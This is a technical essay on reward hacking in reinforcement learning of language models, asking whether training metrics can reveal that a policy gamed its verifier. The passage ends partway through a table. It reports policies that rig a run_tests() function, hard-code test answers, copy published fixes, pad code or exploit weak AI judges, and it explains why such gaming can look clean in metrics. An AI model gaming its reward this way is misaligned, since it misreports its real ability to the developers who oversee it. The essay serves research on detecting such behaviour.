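# What metric profiles can and cannot show about whether a policy gamed its reward

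## What gaming a reward means and what a metric profile contains

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its attempts at a task and making high-scoring kinds of attempts more likely. Developers use it to improve language models at mathematics, programming and other tasks whose results a computer can check. The score is almost never exactly what the developers want. For example, they may want correct programs but reward programs that pass a set of tests. A model can therefore raise its score by getting better at the task or by finding outputs that score well without doing it. Researchers call the second reward hacking, specification gaming, or gaming the reward.

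Developers cannot read every attempt a model makes, so they follow a few averages, such as the mean score and the mean length of an answer. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026), for example, recorded more than 19.3 million attempts across 325 small experimental runs. The averages and their movement over time make up a run's metric profile, and developers often infer from its shape that the model learned the task. The strength of that inference depends on what the averages measure and what counts as gaming.

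### How a policy learns from a proxy reward

The *policy* is the model being trained, which assigns a probability to every possible output for a given input. The *intended objective* is what the designers want from the policy. The *proxy reward* is the score that training uses, and the *verifier* is the program, test suite or AI judge that produces it.

A common algorithm is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. With an automatic verifier it runs as follows.

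1. The training program picks a question and samples a group of answers from the policy. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 answers per question; Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, used 16. Each complete attempt is a *rollout*.
2. The verifier scores each answer, for instance 1 if the final result matches the known solution and 0 if it does not.
3. The program converts each score r into an *advantage*, A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation.
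4. The program adjusts the model so that the tokens (word fragments) of answers with a positive advantage become more probable and those of answers with a negative advantage less so. A clipping rule limits how far one update can push.

Suppose the policy writes eight answers and two pass. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. Every step within an answer gets the same advantage, as *VeriGate* (2026) points out, so a useless step in a passing answer is reinforced as much as the step that solved the problem. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group.

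This calculation uses only the verifier's scores. In one environment that Deng and colleagues built, the prompt states that a function named run_tests() will evaluate the model's code, but does not show that function. The model can write its own version. Code that compiles earns 0.5, plus 3 more if it passes either the real tests or the model's substitute. A correct solution and a wrong one with easy substitute tests can both score 3.5, and within a group they get the same advantage. A flaw like this in the verifier, the data or the environment is called a *loophole*.

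### The items of a metric profile

*Training reward* is the verifier's average score on the current batch of rollouts. In *DAPO*, which trained a model on mathematics problems, it rose steadily in most experiments, but its final value often had little correlation with accuracy on validation problems. The logged average may also cover only selected questions. *DAPO* discards questions whose answers all pass or all fail, since they carry no learning signal. *Unmentioned Checklist Findings Change How Reinforcement Learning Appears to Improve Chest Radiograph* (2026) describes 40-step runs with a similar filter. The logged reward, averaged over each run, was between 0.50 and 0.54, and the paper warns that this number cannot show what the model learned.

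A *held-out score* measures performance on problems outside the training set. *DAPO* used the 2024 edition of AIME, a competition mathematics exam, with 32 attempts per problem. Plain GRPO reached 30% and the full method reached 50%. Wahi (2026) observes in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that scoring new problems with the verifier used in training can expose memorised answers but miss a shortcut that works on that verifier for any problem. An *independent score* is one that training did not use and that does not share the verifier's flaws.

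*Response length* is the mean number of tokens per rollout. *DAPO* uses it together with validation accuracy to judge whether a run is deteriorating.

*Entropy* measures how widely the policy spreads its probability over possible next tokens. It is calculated as −Σ p log p, averaged over positions in the text. Very low entropy means nearly identical answers and little exploration, and very high entropy often accompanies gibberish. Low entropy shows that the model assigns high probability to its own continuations. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) notes that this does not make them right.

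*KL divergence* measures how far the policy has moved from a reference, usually a frozen copy of the starting model. At each position it is the sum over tokens of p log(p/q), where p is the policy's probability and q the reference's, and it is zero when the two agree. Many training recipes penalise it. *DAPO* dropped the penalty on the grounds that models trained for long reasoning move far from the starting model anyway. A large value can therefore be an expected result of the recipe.

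The *spread of rewards* is the standard deviation of scores within a group or batch. It shows how much contrast between good and bad answers remains for training to use.

*Selective-Advantage Entropy-Adaptive Horizon GRPO* (2026) publishes a log with most of these items for a model of three billion parameters. Three of its rows read:

| Step | Solved at first attempt | Mean reward ± spread | KL per token | Entropy (normalised) | Length in tokens |
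|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 85.8% | 6.93 ± 0.60 | 0.0040 | 0.023 | 213 |
| 90 | 85.8% | 6.78 ± 0.16 | 0.0047 | 0.025 | 250 |
| 150 | 85.4% | 6.82 ± 0.20 | 0.0224 | 0.011 | 224 |

Between steps 30 and 150, the divergence grows more than fivefold, the entropy halves and the spread shrinks by two thirds, while the share of solved problems barely moves. The policy clearly changed, but the table does not show what it now writes. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) likewise states that reward and KL do not reflect the content of rollouts, so the language model's developers added counters for repeated text and rare tokens.

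### Three definitions of gaming

The oldest formal definition, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022), concerns a fall in the intended objective. It calls a proxy and a true reward *hackable* if switching from one policy to another can raise the proxy while lowering the true reward. In the paper's example, a robot should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important. If the proxy rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic alone earns more proxy reward than cleaning the other two rooms, though the true rewards are 1 and 2. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom, no two choices of rooms are ranked in opposite orders by the proxy and the true reward.

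This definition applies to pairs of rewards, not to training runs, and it is very strict. Skalse and colleagues prove that when the policy set includes all randomised policies, a pair is unhackable only if both rewards rank every policy identically or one of them is constant. Nearly every real proxy is therefore hackable, including proxies used in training runs where nothing went wrong. They call the definition "arguably too strict" and add that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking.

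*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to a *base policy*. The proxy must correlate with the true reward on the base policy's behaviour, which rules out absurd proxies such as the true reward with its sign reversed. Hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy gets less true reward than the base policy. In the paper's traffic simulator, the proxy is average vehicle speed and the true reward is the negative of total commuting time. The optimised cars block the motorway on-ramps, so traffic already on the motorway runs fast while everyone else is stranded. True reward drops from about −2,280 to about −57,400.

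The choice of threshold matters. If the intended score climbs from 40 to 70 and then slips to 60 while the proxy keeps rising, Laidlaw and colleagues would find no hacking, because 60 still beats 40. Wahi would count the slip as a signal of *overoptimisation*, in which the proxy rises while independently assessed performance falls. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues also measured the loss from the peak in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), and found one in 19.3% of their experiments in small simulated environments.

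A second family of definitions is based on the gap between the two scores. Wahi defines the signed proxy gap of a policy as g = (expected proxy reward) − (expected true reward), and suggests subtracting the starting model's gap to separate an old error from one that training amplified. The gap makes sense only if both rewards are on the same scale, and adding a constant to the proxy changes g. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) works around this by tracking only whether the two scores diverge, not the size of the gap, as the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family grade the same responses every 20 steps. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) defines hacking more loosely, as occurring wherever the proxy greatly overestimates the true reward for some state and action. Taken literally, this definition counts an error as hacking even if the policy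 never encounters it, though the paper's measure of misalignment does weight each error by how often the policy encounters it.

Under the third definition, which is causal, a policy games its reward if it obtains reward through a loophole and that reward disappears when someone closes the loophole. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, come close to this definition when they ask that reports of reward hacking state whether the behaviour persists after the loophole is closed. How to close a loophole depends on where the flaw is. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates flaws in the reward signal, which call for new scoring rules, from gaps in the environment, which call for bug fixes or new constraints, but acknowledges that the boundary is fuzzy.

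This definition differs most from the other two on gaps in the environment. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) studies agents that must repair a bug in an old snapshot of a software project and that try to recover the published repair from the environment. A copied repair is correct, so it passes the hidden tests and would pass any independent tests of the patch. The true score therefore does not fall, and the reward does not diverge from it. Only a rerun without access to the published repair can show whether the agent could have fixed the bug itself.

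### Four hard cases

The invented figures below are percentages of tasks before and after training. In this example, we assume that a gamed task earns no reward once the loophole is closed.

| Case | Proxy score | Solved (intended score) | Gamed | Gap between scores | Reward lost on closing the loophole |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learns and games at once | 30 → 70 | 30 → 45 | 0 → 25 | 0 → 25 | 25 |
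| Exploit present before training | 50 → 70 | 30 → 50 | 20 → 20 | 20 → 20 | 20 |
| Exploit leaves quality unchanged | 30 → 70 | 30 → 30 | 0 → 40 | 0 → 40 | 40 |
| Verifier adds 10 to every score | 40 → 60 | 30 → 50 | 0 → 0 | 10 → 10 | 0 |

The intended score never falls for any of the four policies, so none of them is hacking under the first definition. A test for a widening gap flags the policy that learns and games at the same time and the one whose quality stays flat, but it misses the policy that used an exploit from the start. A test for any gap flags all four, including the one whose gap is a harmless constant. The causal definition flags only the three policies that use a loophole.

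A single rollout can mix learning and gaming. Some programs in Deng and colleagues' experiments solved the problem and also supplied a rigged run_tests(). The researchers label these programs as hacks because they show an intent to cheat. Under the causal definition, they are failed or needless attempts at gaming, since the code passes the real tests and keeps its reward when the loophole closes. Both labels are reasonable, but the researchers' label describes the policy's tendencies, while the causal one describes how much of the score is real.

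Exploits that predate training are common, because GRPO can only reinforce behavior the policy already produces occasionally. Deng and colleagues measured how often starting models hacked and found that models with higher initial rates did not reliably reach the point where half of all rollouts were hacks any sooner. In the invented example, the policy's 20-point gain is entirely genuine, but 20 of its final 70 points come from an exploit it already had before training. Comparing the policy with the base policy, as Laidlaw and colleagues do, hides this because the baseline includes the old exploit.

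Wahi reports a real exploit that left quality unchanged, though it came from automatically rewriting a prompt, not from training a model's weights. One revision adopted vocabulary that an AI judge favoured, which raised the pass rate for "rationale alignment" from 23.1% to 80.0% but did not change the system's precision in identifying defects. Skalse and colleagues explicitly allow one reward in an unhackable pair to rise while the other stays level.

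The constant error, also from Wahi, makes the proxy equal to the true reward plus a fixed amount c. Such a proxy still ranks all outputs correctly. In GRPO, c raises each score and the group mean equally, so the advantages do not change. Correcting the verifier would lower the score of every output, honest or not, by c, so a drop in score after a repair is evidence of gaming only if it depends on what the policy did. A pass/fail checker errs by accepting wrong outputs or rejecting correct ones, at rates that can differ between kinds of output, so its error cannot be constant.

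From here on, *gaming* has the causal meaning of earning reward that depends on a loophole and disappears when the loophole is removed. *Overoptimisation* means that the proxy rises while the intended objective falls. Many papers do not separate the two. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025), for example, defines hacking as maximising the proxy through loopholes and performing poorly on the true objective as a result, which leaves no term for a policy that exploits a loophole and still improves on that objective.

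A metric profile can show overoptimisation if it includes a good independent score, because overoptimisation is a relationship between two curves. Gaming depends on what would happen under a changed verifier or environment, but a training log records only what happened under the existing one. The causal definition of gaming is also hard to apply, because someone must first suspect a particular loophole and find a way to close it without also rejecting honest work. A definition based on falling scores would be easier to apply, but it would not count any of the three exploiting policies in the table as gaming. Two of them have the same training-reward curve, from 30 to 70, although one gained 15 points of skill and the other gained none.

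## The argument from clean metrics to genuine learning

Developers seldom write this argument out in full. Its premises are as follows.

1. If the policy had gamed its reward, the metrics would show it. An independent score would stall or fall while the training reward rose, or response length, entropy or KL divergence would move abnormally.
2. The metrics show nothing of the kind.
3. An improvement that does not come from gaming comes from learning the task.

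The argument is valid, so anyone who doubts that the policy learned the task has to doubt a premise. Developers can usually check the premise that the metrics look normal. The premise that only learning remains once gaming is excluded is doubtful. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (Xin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that rewarding only the format and length of answers produced gains in mathematics close to those from rewarding correct answers. But the argument depends mostly on the premise that gaming would show in the metrics.

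### Why gaming might be expected to show

Let c be the share of tasks that the policy solves properly and h the share on which the verifier accepts a wrong output. The best reason to expect gaming to show up in the metrics is that a higher h tends to make h grow faster. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) models training as smooth, noise-free ascent on the verifier's score. Let q = h/(c + h) be the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. In this model, q rises exactly when L + q·d² is positive. L measures whether the parameter changes that favour correct outputs over rejected ones also favour wrongly accepted outputs over correct ones. d measures how far apart two directions of parameter change are, one favouring wrongly accepted outputs and the other correct ones. The term q·d² is never negative, and for a given d it grows with q, so the more a policy games, the more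 strongly training favours further gaming.

If this feedback continues long enough, gaming becomes the dominant behavior, and any reasonable independent score would reveal it. Moya and colleagues produced such a case with a small language model that had to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with a wrong beginning and a correct ending. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% of all answers were correct.

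However, L can be negative and large enough to cancel the feedback. The same researchers also simulated simple one-step decision problems with different starting values of q. When q started at 50%, correctness fell throughout. When q started at 30%, correctness rose and then fell. When q started at 10%, correctness and verifier reward both rose for the whole recorded run, so a developer watching those two curves would have seen nothing unusual, even though the policy was producing wrongly accepted outputs from the start.

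### How recent papers use the argument

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, plainly states the claim that gaming shows up in the metrics. In one run, the training score had climbed to about 0.50 by step 1,000, while exact-match accuracy on held-out questions had fallen from 26.8% to 19.9%. The collection calls this divergence the signature of reward hacking and says that readers who have seen it once will recognise it everywhere. The run is a clear case of overoptimisation, but it was identified by its divergence, so it cannot show how often gaming occurs without one.

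Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) go further in *CodeScaler*, inferring from a lack of divergence that the policy did not game its reward. They trained a reward model that scores programs without running them, then used it as the proxy reward for an eight-billion-parameter language model. To check for reward hacking, they extended one run from 250 to 650 steps and evaluated it every 50 steps. The reward model's score and the share of problems solved at the first attempt both rose steadily. They describe this in the plot's caption as "confirming the absence of reward hacking", and more cautiously in the main text as empirical evidence against hacking over long runs.

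Their evidence of learning is good. In the standard 250-step run, the average score on four programming benchmarks, all graded by running the code, rose from 24.96 to 38.56, compared with 37.01 for training directly on test results. The evidence that no gaming occurred is much weaker. Zhu and colleagues found that, among programs the reward model ranked top in their group, wrong ones were 28% longer than correct ones and contained 37% more algorithmic keywords. A policy could learn both to write better programs and to pad them, and both curves would rise.

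*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that as the proxy reward rises during training, the policy normally both improves and exploits more of the verifier's errors. The paper compares a weak AI judge, which agreed with a reference panel 76–82% of the time, with a stronger one that agreed 92% of the time. The stronger judge reduced exploitation but did not eliminate it. A policy can therefore learn something and still game its reward, and a rising independent score mainly supports the conclusion that it learned something.

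Other papers build the inference into a definition or apply it to a single metric. *Predictable GRPO* (Ghosh, Nimmaturi and colleagues, 2026) defines a healthy run as "one in which train and eval co-saturate", meaning that training reward and held-out reward approach their plateaus at the same rate, and defines reward hacking as the failure to do so. *TRACER* (2026), which trains language models to simulate users in conversation, reports that response length fell early in training and then stayed stable. It infers that the reward gain was "not achieved by simply generating increasingly longer responses". This inference is sound, since answers that get shorter cannot be earning reward by getting longer, but it excludes only one way of gaming.

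### What a second score can identify

If the verifier accepts every proper solution, the observed score is

p = c + h.

Any given p fits many combinations of c and h. Developers therefore turn to a second evaluation. Suppose that it also accepts every proper solution, and that it accepts a fraction f of the wrong outputs that the training verifier accepted. This fraction is the *exploit transfer*. The second score is

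p′ = c + f·h,

and the gap between the scores is p − p′ = (1 − f)·h. When f = 0, the second evaluation measures c exactly. When f = 1, the gap is zero however much the policy games.

A hypothetical policy starts with c = 40% and h = 2% of tasks, so p = 42%. Two training runs each raise p to 60%, but run A improves the policy's real performance and run B damages it.

| | Solved properly (c) | Wrongly accepted (h) | First score (p) | Second score, f = 0.9 | Second score, f = 0.5 | Second score, f = 0 |
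|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40 | 2 | 42 | 41.8 | 41 | 40 |
| Run A | 46 | 14 | 60 | 58.6 | 53 | 46 |
| Run B | 36 | 24 | 60 | 57.6 | 48 | 36 |

With f = 0.9, the second score rises to 58.6 in run A and to 57.6 in run B. On a test of 500 problems with one attempt each, the standard error of a score near 58% is about 2.2 points, so a one-point difference would be indistinguishable from noise. Even with f = 0.5, run B appears to gain seven points when it actually loses four. In general, the second score changes by Δc + f·Δh. For run B this is −4 + 22f, which is positive whenever f exceeds about 0.18. An evaluation that catches four out of five wrong outputs would therefore still show a slight improvement.

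A larger test reduces the noise but leaves f unknown. Solving the two equations gives the real performance, c = (p′ − f·p)/(1 − f), which a developer can calculate if they know f, but guessing f can give almost any answer. Suppose p goes from 42 to 60 and p′ from 41.8 to 58.6, both measured without error. If f is 0.8, the policy's real performance rose from 41 to 53. If f is 0.9, it rose from 40 to 46. If f is 0.95, it fell from 38 to 32.

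Few studies allow even a rough estimate of f. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) is one that does. It gave coding agents hard programming problems along with a file of tests that the agents could read and edit, and held back a random 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten. On the 145 problems with unambiguous tests, Claude Code and Codex together submitted eight programs that passed the visible tests without solving the general problem. Two hard-coded the answers and six used a makeshift rule. Three of the eight, all using makeshift rules, also passed the held-back tests, which gives an f of roughly 0.4. The sample is tiny, and the agents were not being trained on the tests, but the results suggest that f depends on the kind of exploit. If a policy moves from hard-coding to makeshift rules during training, f rises, and the second score can improve without any change in c or h.

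Gabor and colleagues also found four honest programs, across three agents, that passed the visible tests but failed a held-back test, typically because of a missed edge case or slow code. The equations above leave out such errors, which can cause a gap between the scores without any gaming.

*SeekJudge* (2026) provides a measured version of p and p′. It trained agents to operate desktop computers and judged every training attempt with both the reward model in use and the rule-based checks of OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks. Over 75 training steps, the pass rate rose more under the reward model than under the rules, by 4.2 points for the SeekJudge reward model, 25.0 for CUAJudge and 2.9 for OS-Themis. If the rules accept some of the same wrong attempts, the actual rise in wrongly accepted attempts was larger. For CUAJudge, it would be about 31 points instead of 25 if f were 0.2.

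The OS-Themis result needs a different reading because its pass rate stayed well below that of the rules, by 16.9 points at the start and 13.9 at the end. Under p = c + h and p′ = c + f·h, p can never be lower than p′, so this reward model must have rejected many attempts that the rules accepted. Its 2.9-point excess may just mean that it rejected fewer good attempts as training went on.

The equations also clarify what the test by Ghosh and colleagues measures. They trained on grade-school mathematics problems with a reward for the correct final answer, and tracked the corresponding reward on held-out problems. A policy that reaches correct numbers through faulty reasoning, or that exploits a flaw in how the program extracts the answer, earns both rewards, so f is 1 for such exploits. Their plot also rescales each curve by its own starting value and plateau, so it can reveal a held-out score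 that lags behind the training score, but not one that rises too little. For example, if c in run A climbs from 40 to 46 at the same pace as p climbs from 42 to 60, both rescaled curves go from 0 to 1 together. The run then looks free of gaming even when the evaluation has f = 0, although gaming accounts for two thirds of the gain in p.

### Why a fuller training log does not help

Moya and colleagues prove that, without outside knowledge of what counts as correct, even a complete log of every prompt, output, verifier verdict, probability and gradient cannot show whether a policy gamed its reward. They compare two possible worlds with the same starting model, verifier and training algorithm. Every accepted output is correct in the first world, while some are wrong in the second. Training uses only the verifier's verdicts, which are the same in both worlds, so every possible log is equally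 likely in each. Any alarm computed from the log is therefore equally likely to go off in either world. Entropy, KL divergence and response length are all functions of the log, so no combination of them can distinguish the two worlds.

The theorem allows any labelling of the accepted outputs, provided that the verifier has no false rejections. But someone who reads a program that replaces the function meant to test it knows that the replacement is not part of a solution, and can exclude every labelling that counts it as one. The theorem therefore does not rule out finding gaming by reading outputs, but it does show that doing so requires knowledge of the task that the verifier did not supply. Aggregate metrics are badly suited to using such knowledge, because averaging discards the text that a reader would need.

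Developers can also use what they know about how policies usually game rewards. If past exploits usually lengthened answers, stable length is some evidence that a policy did not game its reward. This inference is statistical, and its strength depends on how consistently gaming and longer answers occur together.

### A clean profile as evidence

Bayes' rule shows how much a clean profile should change a developer's mind. Let π be the probability, before anyone looks at the metrics, that a run involved serious gaming. Let a be the share of gamed runs whose profiles look clean and b the share of honest runs whose profiles look clean. After a clean profile, the probability of gaming is

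π·a / (π·a + (1 − π)·b).

The table shows the result for several values of a, with π = 30% and b = 90%. At this value of b, one honest run in ten looks suspicious by accident.

| Gamed runs that look clean (a) | Probability of gaming after a clean profile | Probability of gaming after a suspicious profile |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | 80% |
| 50% | 19% | 68% |
| 85% | 29% | 39% |
| 90% | 30% | 30% |

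If a, the share of gamed runs that look clean, is 50%, a clean profile lowers the probability that the policy gamed its reward from 30% to about 19%. If a is 85%, the probability falls only to about 29%, and the developer has learned almost nothing. The three-premise argument in effect assumes that a is zero. If a were 5%, the argument would still be strong, but it would no longer be a proof.

Researchers rarely measure *a*, the share of gamed runs with ordinary-looking profiles. Measuring it requires a set of runs identified as gamed by evidence other than the metrics. Published cases are a poor substitute because people often find gaming when a curve looks wrong, as in *What Broke & Why*, and miss gamed runs that show no visible sign. An estimate of *a* from such cases will be too low. The 325 runs by Deng and colleagues are better suited because they record, for each step, both the rewards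 and the hacks that a separate detector found. Someone could use them to calculate how many of the gamed runs had ordinary-looking profiles. The result would apply only to small models, two deliberately built loopholes, and hacks that the detector can recognise.

The prior π is also hard to estimate, partly because it depends on what counts as a gamed run. Run B in the example above would not reach the 50% threshold that Deng and colleagues use, even though 24% of its rollouts were wrongly accepted and its real performance was declining. The prior also varies with the training recipe, and runs of the same recipe differ by chance. When Deng and colleagues used five runs of a recipe to predict the median onset in five more, the prediction was off by about 24% on average. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reports that easier training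 problems made hacking slower to develop and less common. A 30% prior taken from one project may therefore be much too high or too low for another.

Normal readings on several metrics are weaker evidence of honest learning when the metrics tend to agree. Suppose 30% of runs are gamed, and a developer checks two metrics, each of which looks normal in half of gamed runs and 90% of honest ones. If the metrics vary independently within each group, two normal readings lower the probability of gaming to about 12%. If they always agree, the probability is 19%, the same as after one normal reading. Length, entropy and KL divergence all summarise the same outputs, so an exploit that resembles ordinary work on one of them may well resemble it on the others.

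### Severe tests and construct validity

A developer who doesn't know the prior can still ask how likely a gamed run would have been to fail the check. This question is central to the philosopher of science Deborah Mayo's account of evidence. She argues that data that agree with a claim support it only if the claim has passed a *severe test*, one that would very probably have produced a worse result if the claim were false. A check that gamed runs pass 85% of the time is not severe, so passing it is very weak evidence that a run didn't game its reward, however good the curves look.

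How severe a test is depends on which alternative explanation a developer wants to rule out. The falling response length in *TRACER* severely tests whether the policy earned its reward by padding answers, but it does not test whether the policy learned phrases that the scorer happens to rate highly. The benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues used would have exposed a policy that wrote only long, impressive programs that did not work, but they are a less severe test for programs that pass weak tests. In the paper's own example, a synthetic problem allows inputs up to 30 but its tests stop at 9, so a solution whose running time grows exponentially passes every test and is useless on larger inputs. If both the reward model's training labels and the final evaluation came from tests with this gap, the program would look correct at every stage.

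Extending the run to 650 steps tests for gaming that begins late, but it is a weak test for gaming that starts early and levels off. In the coding environment of *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, doubling the training on easy problems from 400 to 800 steps left both hacking rates and performance almost unchanged. A developer who saw stable metrics over the second half of such a run would have learned that the amount of hacking was steady, but not how much there was.

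A related concept in measurement theory is *construct validity*, which Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl introduced in 1955. It is the degree to which a test measures the attribute its users think it measures. "Mathematical reasoning" and "programming ability" are constructs because nobody observes them directly, and a benchmark score is only an indicator of them. Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske added in 1959 that agreement between two tests is better evidence of validity when the tests use different methods, because similar tests can agree through a shared flaw. Exploit transfer quantifies this concern. A second test suite written the same way as the first will tend to have a high f, so agreement between the two provides little reassurance.

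*SpecBench* (2026) shows a measure losing validity as scores rise. The benchmark gives coding agents long software projects with public tests of individual features, and also scores them on hidden tests of realistic uses that the specification implies. Both weak and strong models scored close to the maximum on the public tests. Weaker models did much worse on the hidden tests, and the strongest models also had a gap, though a smaller one. Near the top of its range, the public score no longer distinguished a working system from a collection of parts that each passed a test.

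A low hidden score in *SpecBench* shows that the public score overstated the agent's ability. It does not establish gaming in the causal sense, since an agent can fail to make its parts work together without exploiting anything. Wahi recommends that studies state what their independent evaluation measures and not treat it as an oracle. For the run by Zhu and colleagues, that measure would be "the share of benchmark problems on which the policy's first program passed the available tests". That share rose, but the claim that the policy did not game its reward model is much stronger than this result supports.

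## Comparing the training reward with an independent score

The best-supported sign of gaming in a metric profile is a training reward that keeps rising while an independent score stalls or falls. A fall is the stronger evidence because, if both scores grade the same outputs and the verifier rejects no good work, the verifier must be wrongly accepting more outputs when the reward rises and the number of proper solutions falls. A stall is more ambiguous, and a score that rises more slowly than the reward is even more so, because several harmless processes also produce a lag.

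### How the two scores come apart

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, systematically measured the fall in the true score. Tracking that score through a training run would have required many human judgements, so they used a reward model with six billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of human raters. It labelled which answer it scored higher in each of 100,000 pairs. The researchers trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, optimised a language model against a proxy, and scored the resulting answers with both the proxy and the gold model. Because the gold model defined what counted as good in this experiment, its score was the intended objective itself.

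They optimised in two ways. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, which leaves the model's weights alone, while reinforcement learning changes the weights. With both methods the gold score first rose and later fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these curves fit the gold score R:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

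The constants α and β depend on the proxy's size and training data. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at d = exp(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.4, the gold score under reinforcement learning peaks at about 1.8 when d is 4.5 and returns to its starting value when d is 12.2.

Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve from data up to n = 1,000, and it then successfully predicted gold scores up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning curve also holds beyond their set-up. *Direct alignment* methods train a model on preference comparisons without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula fits these methods' win rates, as judged by GPT-4, with half the error of a quadratic in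 the divergence.

A developer cannot use these formulas to find the peak from a training log, because estimating α and β requires gold scores. The proxy and gold scores both rise before the peak, although the gap between them already shows some exploitation of the proxy's errors.

Part of that gap can arise without any learned exploit. Suppose the proxy is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and noise are both normally distributed. Choosing outputs with high proxy scores then selects partly for quality and partly for lucky noise. The expected gold score rises by Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise)) for each point of proxy score, so with equal variances it rises half as fast as the proxy, but it never falls. Gao and colleagues therefore conclude that this simple kind of noise cannot fully explain the observed decline. For the same reason, a widening gap between two rising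 curves is much weaker evidence of gaming than a fall in the gold score.

### Why agreement so far does not guarantee agreement later

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied how the training reward and the true reward diverge as agents become more capable. They built nine flawed proxy rewards across four simulated environments (road traffic, a pandemic response, blood-glucose control and an Atari game) and trained networks whose sizes differed by two to four orders of magnitude. As network size increased, the true reward fell for five of the nine proxies, and for four of those five it dropped suddenly at a threshold size.

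One traffic proxy is average speed, as in Laidlaw and colleagues' simulator. Small networks learned to merge a car onto the motorway with slight disruption to other vehicles, and only large ones learned to exploit the proxy by stopping the car on the ramp. There was no sign of this in the small networks' scores, because stopping was a different strategy rather than a more extreme form of merging.

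These sudden drops mean that a developer who has validated a reward on a small model cannot assume it is safe for a larger one. They appear in comparisons between separately trained networks, so they do not show that a single run will collapse without warning. Longer training can also lower the true reward. In the Atari game, one proxy gave too little weight to smooth movement. The proxy and true rewards rose together at first, but further training then raised the proxy reward and lowered the true one. The paper's summary of all nine proxies records no drop for this one, so a proxy can look harmless in one comparison and fail in another.

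The true reward can also fall without the proxy rising. When Pan and colleagues gave the traffic agent finer control of its acceleration, the proxy reward stayed roughly constant while the true reward declined. In an Atari task where the two rewards generally agreed, some agents still exploited a simulator bug that froze their plane at the start of the level, where it could survive without shooting.

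Language models show the same delay. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of imperfect verifiers. In one study, the reward from a fine-tuned AI judge diverged from the true score near step 450. In another, the reward came from a fixed program that checked logic puzzles, and it began to diverge at about step 250. A developer who stopped either comparison at step 200 would have seen agreement.

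### A panel of judges for rubric rewards

In open-ended fields such as medicine, no program can check an answer, so developers often use a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria for each question. An AI judge decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* contains the most detailed comparison of such a reward with an independent score. The researchers trained a seven-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions, once with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B) in each field. A panel of three other models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, then graded answers to 300 test questions per field. The training judge and the panel graded the same answers with the same rubrics, so comparing their scores isolates the training judge's errors.

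Every 25 training steps, they calculated

exploitation rate = Σ w·N·J / Σ w·N,

where the sums run over all criteria for all test questions. The weight of a criterion is w. N is 1 if the training judge credits the criterion now but did not at the previous check, and 0 otherwise. J is 1 if all three panel members reject it. The rate is thus the weighted share of newly earned credit that the whole panel considers undeserved.

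Under the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Medical runs with 14- and 32-billion-parameter policies also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points. Under the strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. The weak judge typically gave full credit for meeting one half of a two-part criterion, or for a claim that the answer only implied.

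The rise from 39% to 65% could come entirely from a fall in genuine improvement, with no increase in undeserved credit. Suppose 100 equally weighted criteria are newly credited at an early check, 39 of them wrongly. If 60 are newly credited at a late check, again 39 of them wrongly, the rate is 65%. The paper also states that training produces more errors of the same kinds, which suggests that the number of wrong credits rose too, but the rate alone cannot distinguish an increase in wrong credits from a decrease in correct ones.

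The panel also makes mistakes. On about 3,200 criteria per field that human experts had graded, its members scored 79 to 81 on macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives passes and fails equal weight. GPT-OSS-120B scored 80 in both fields, no worse than the panel, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76 and 75. Some of the 15–21% "exploitation" under the strong judge may therefore be errors by the panel. Requiring all three members to reject a criterion guards against such errors, but it also misses any credit that the training judge and at least one member both give wrongly. Such shared errors are plausible because GPT-5.4 and both training judges come from OpenAI.

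An outside benchmark, HealthBench, gives some support. It consists of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and another AI model, GPT-4.1, graded the answers. The scores below are percentages.

| Step | Panel score, weak judge | HealthBench, weak judge | HealthBench, strong judge |
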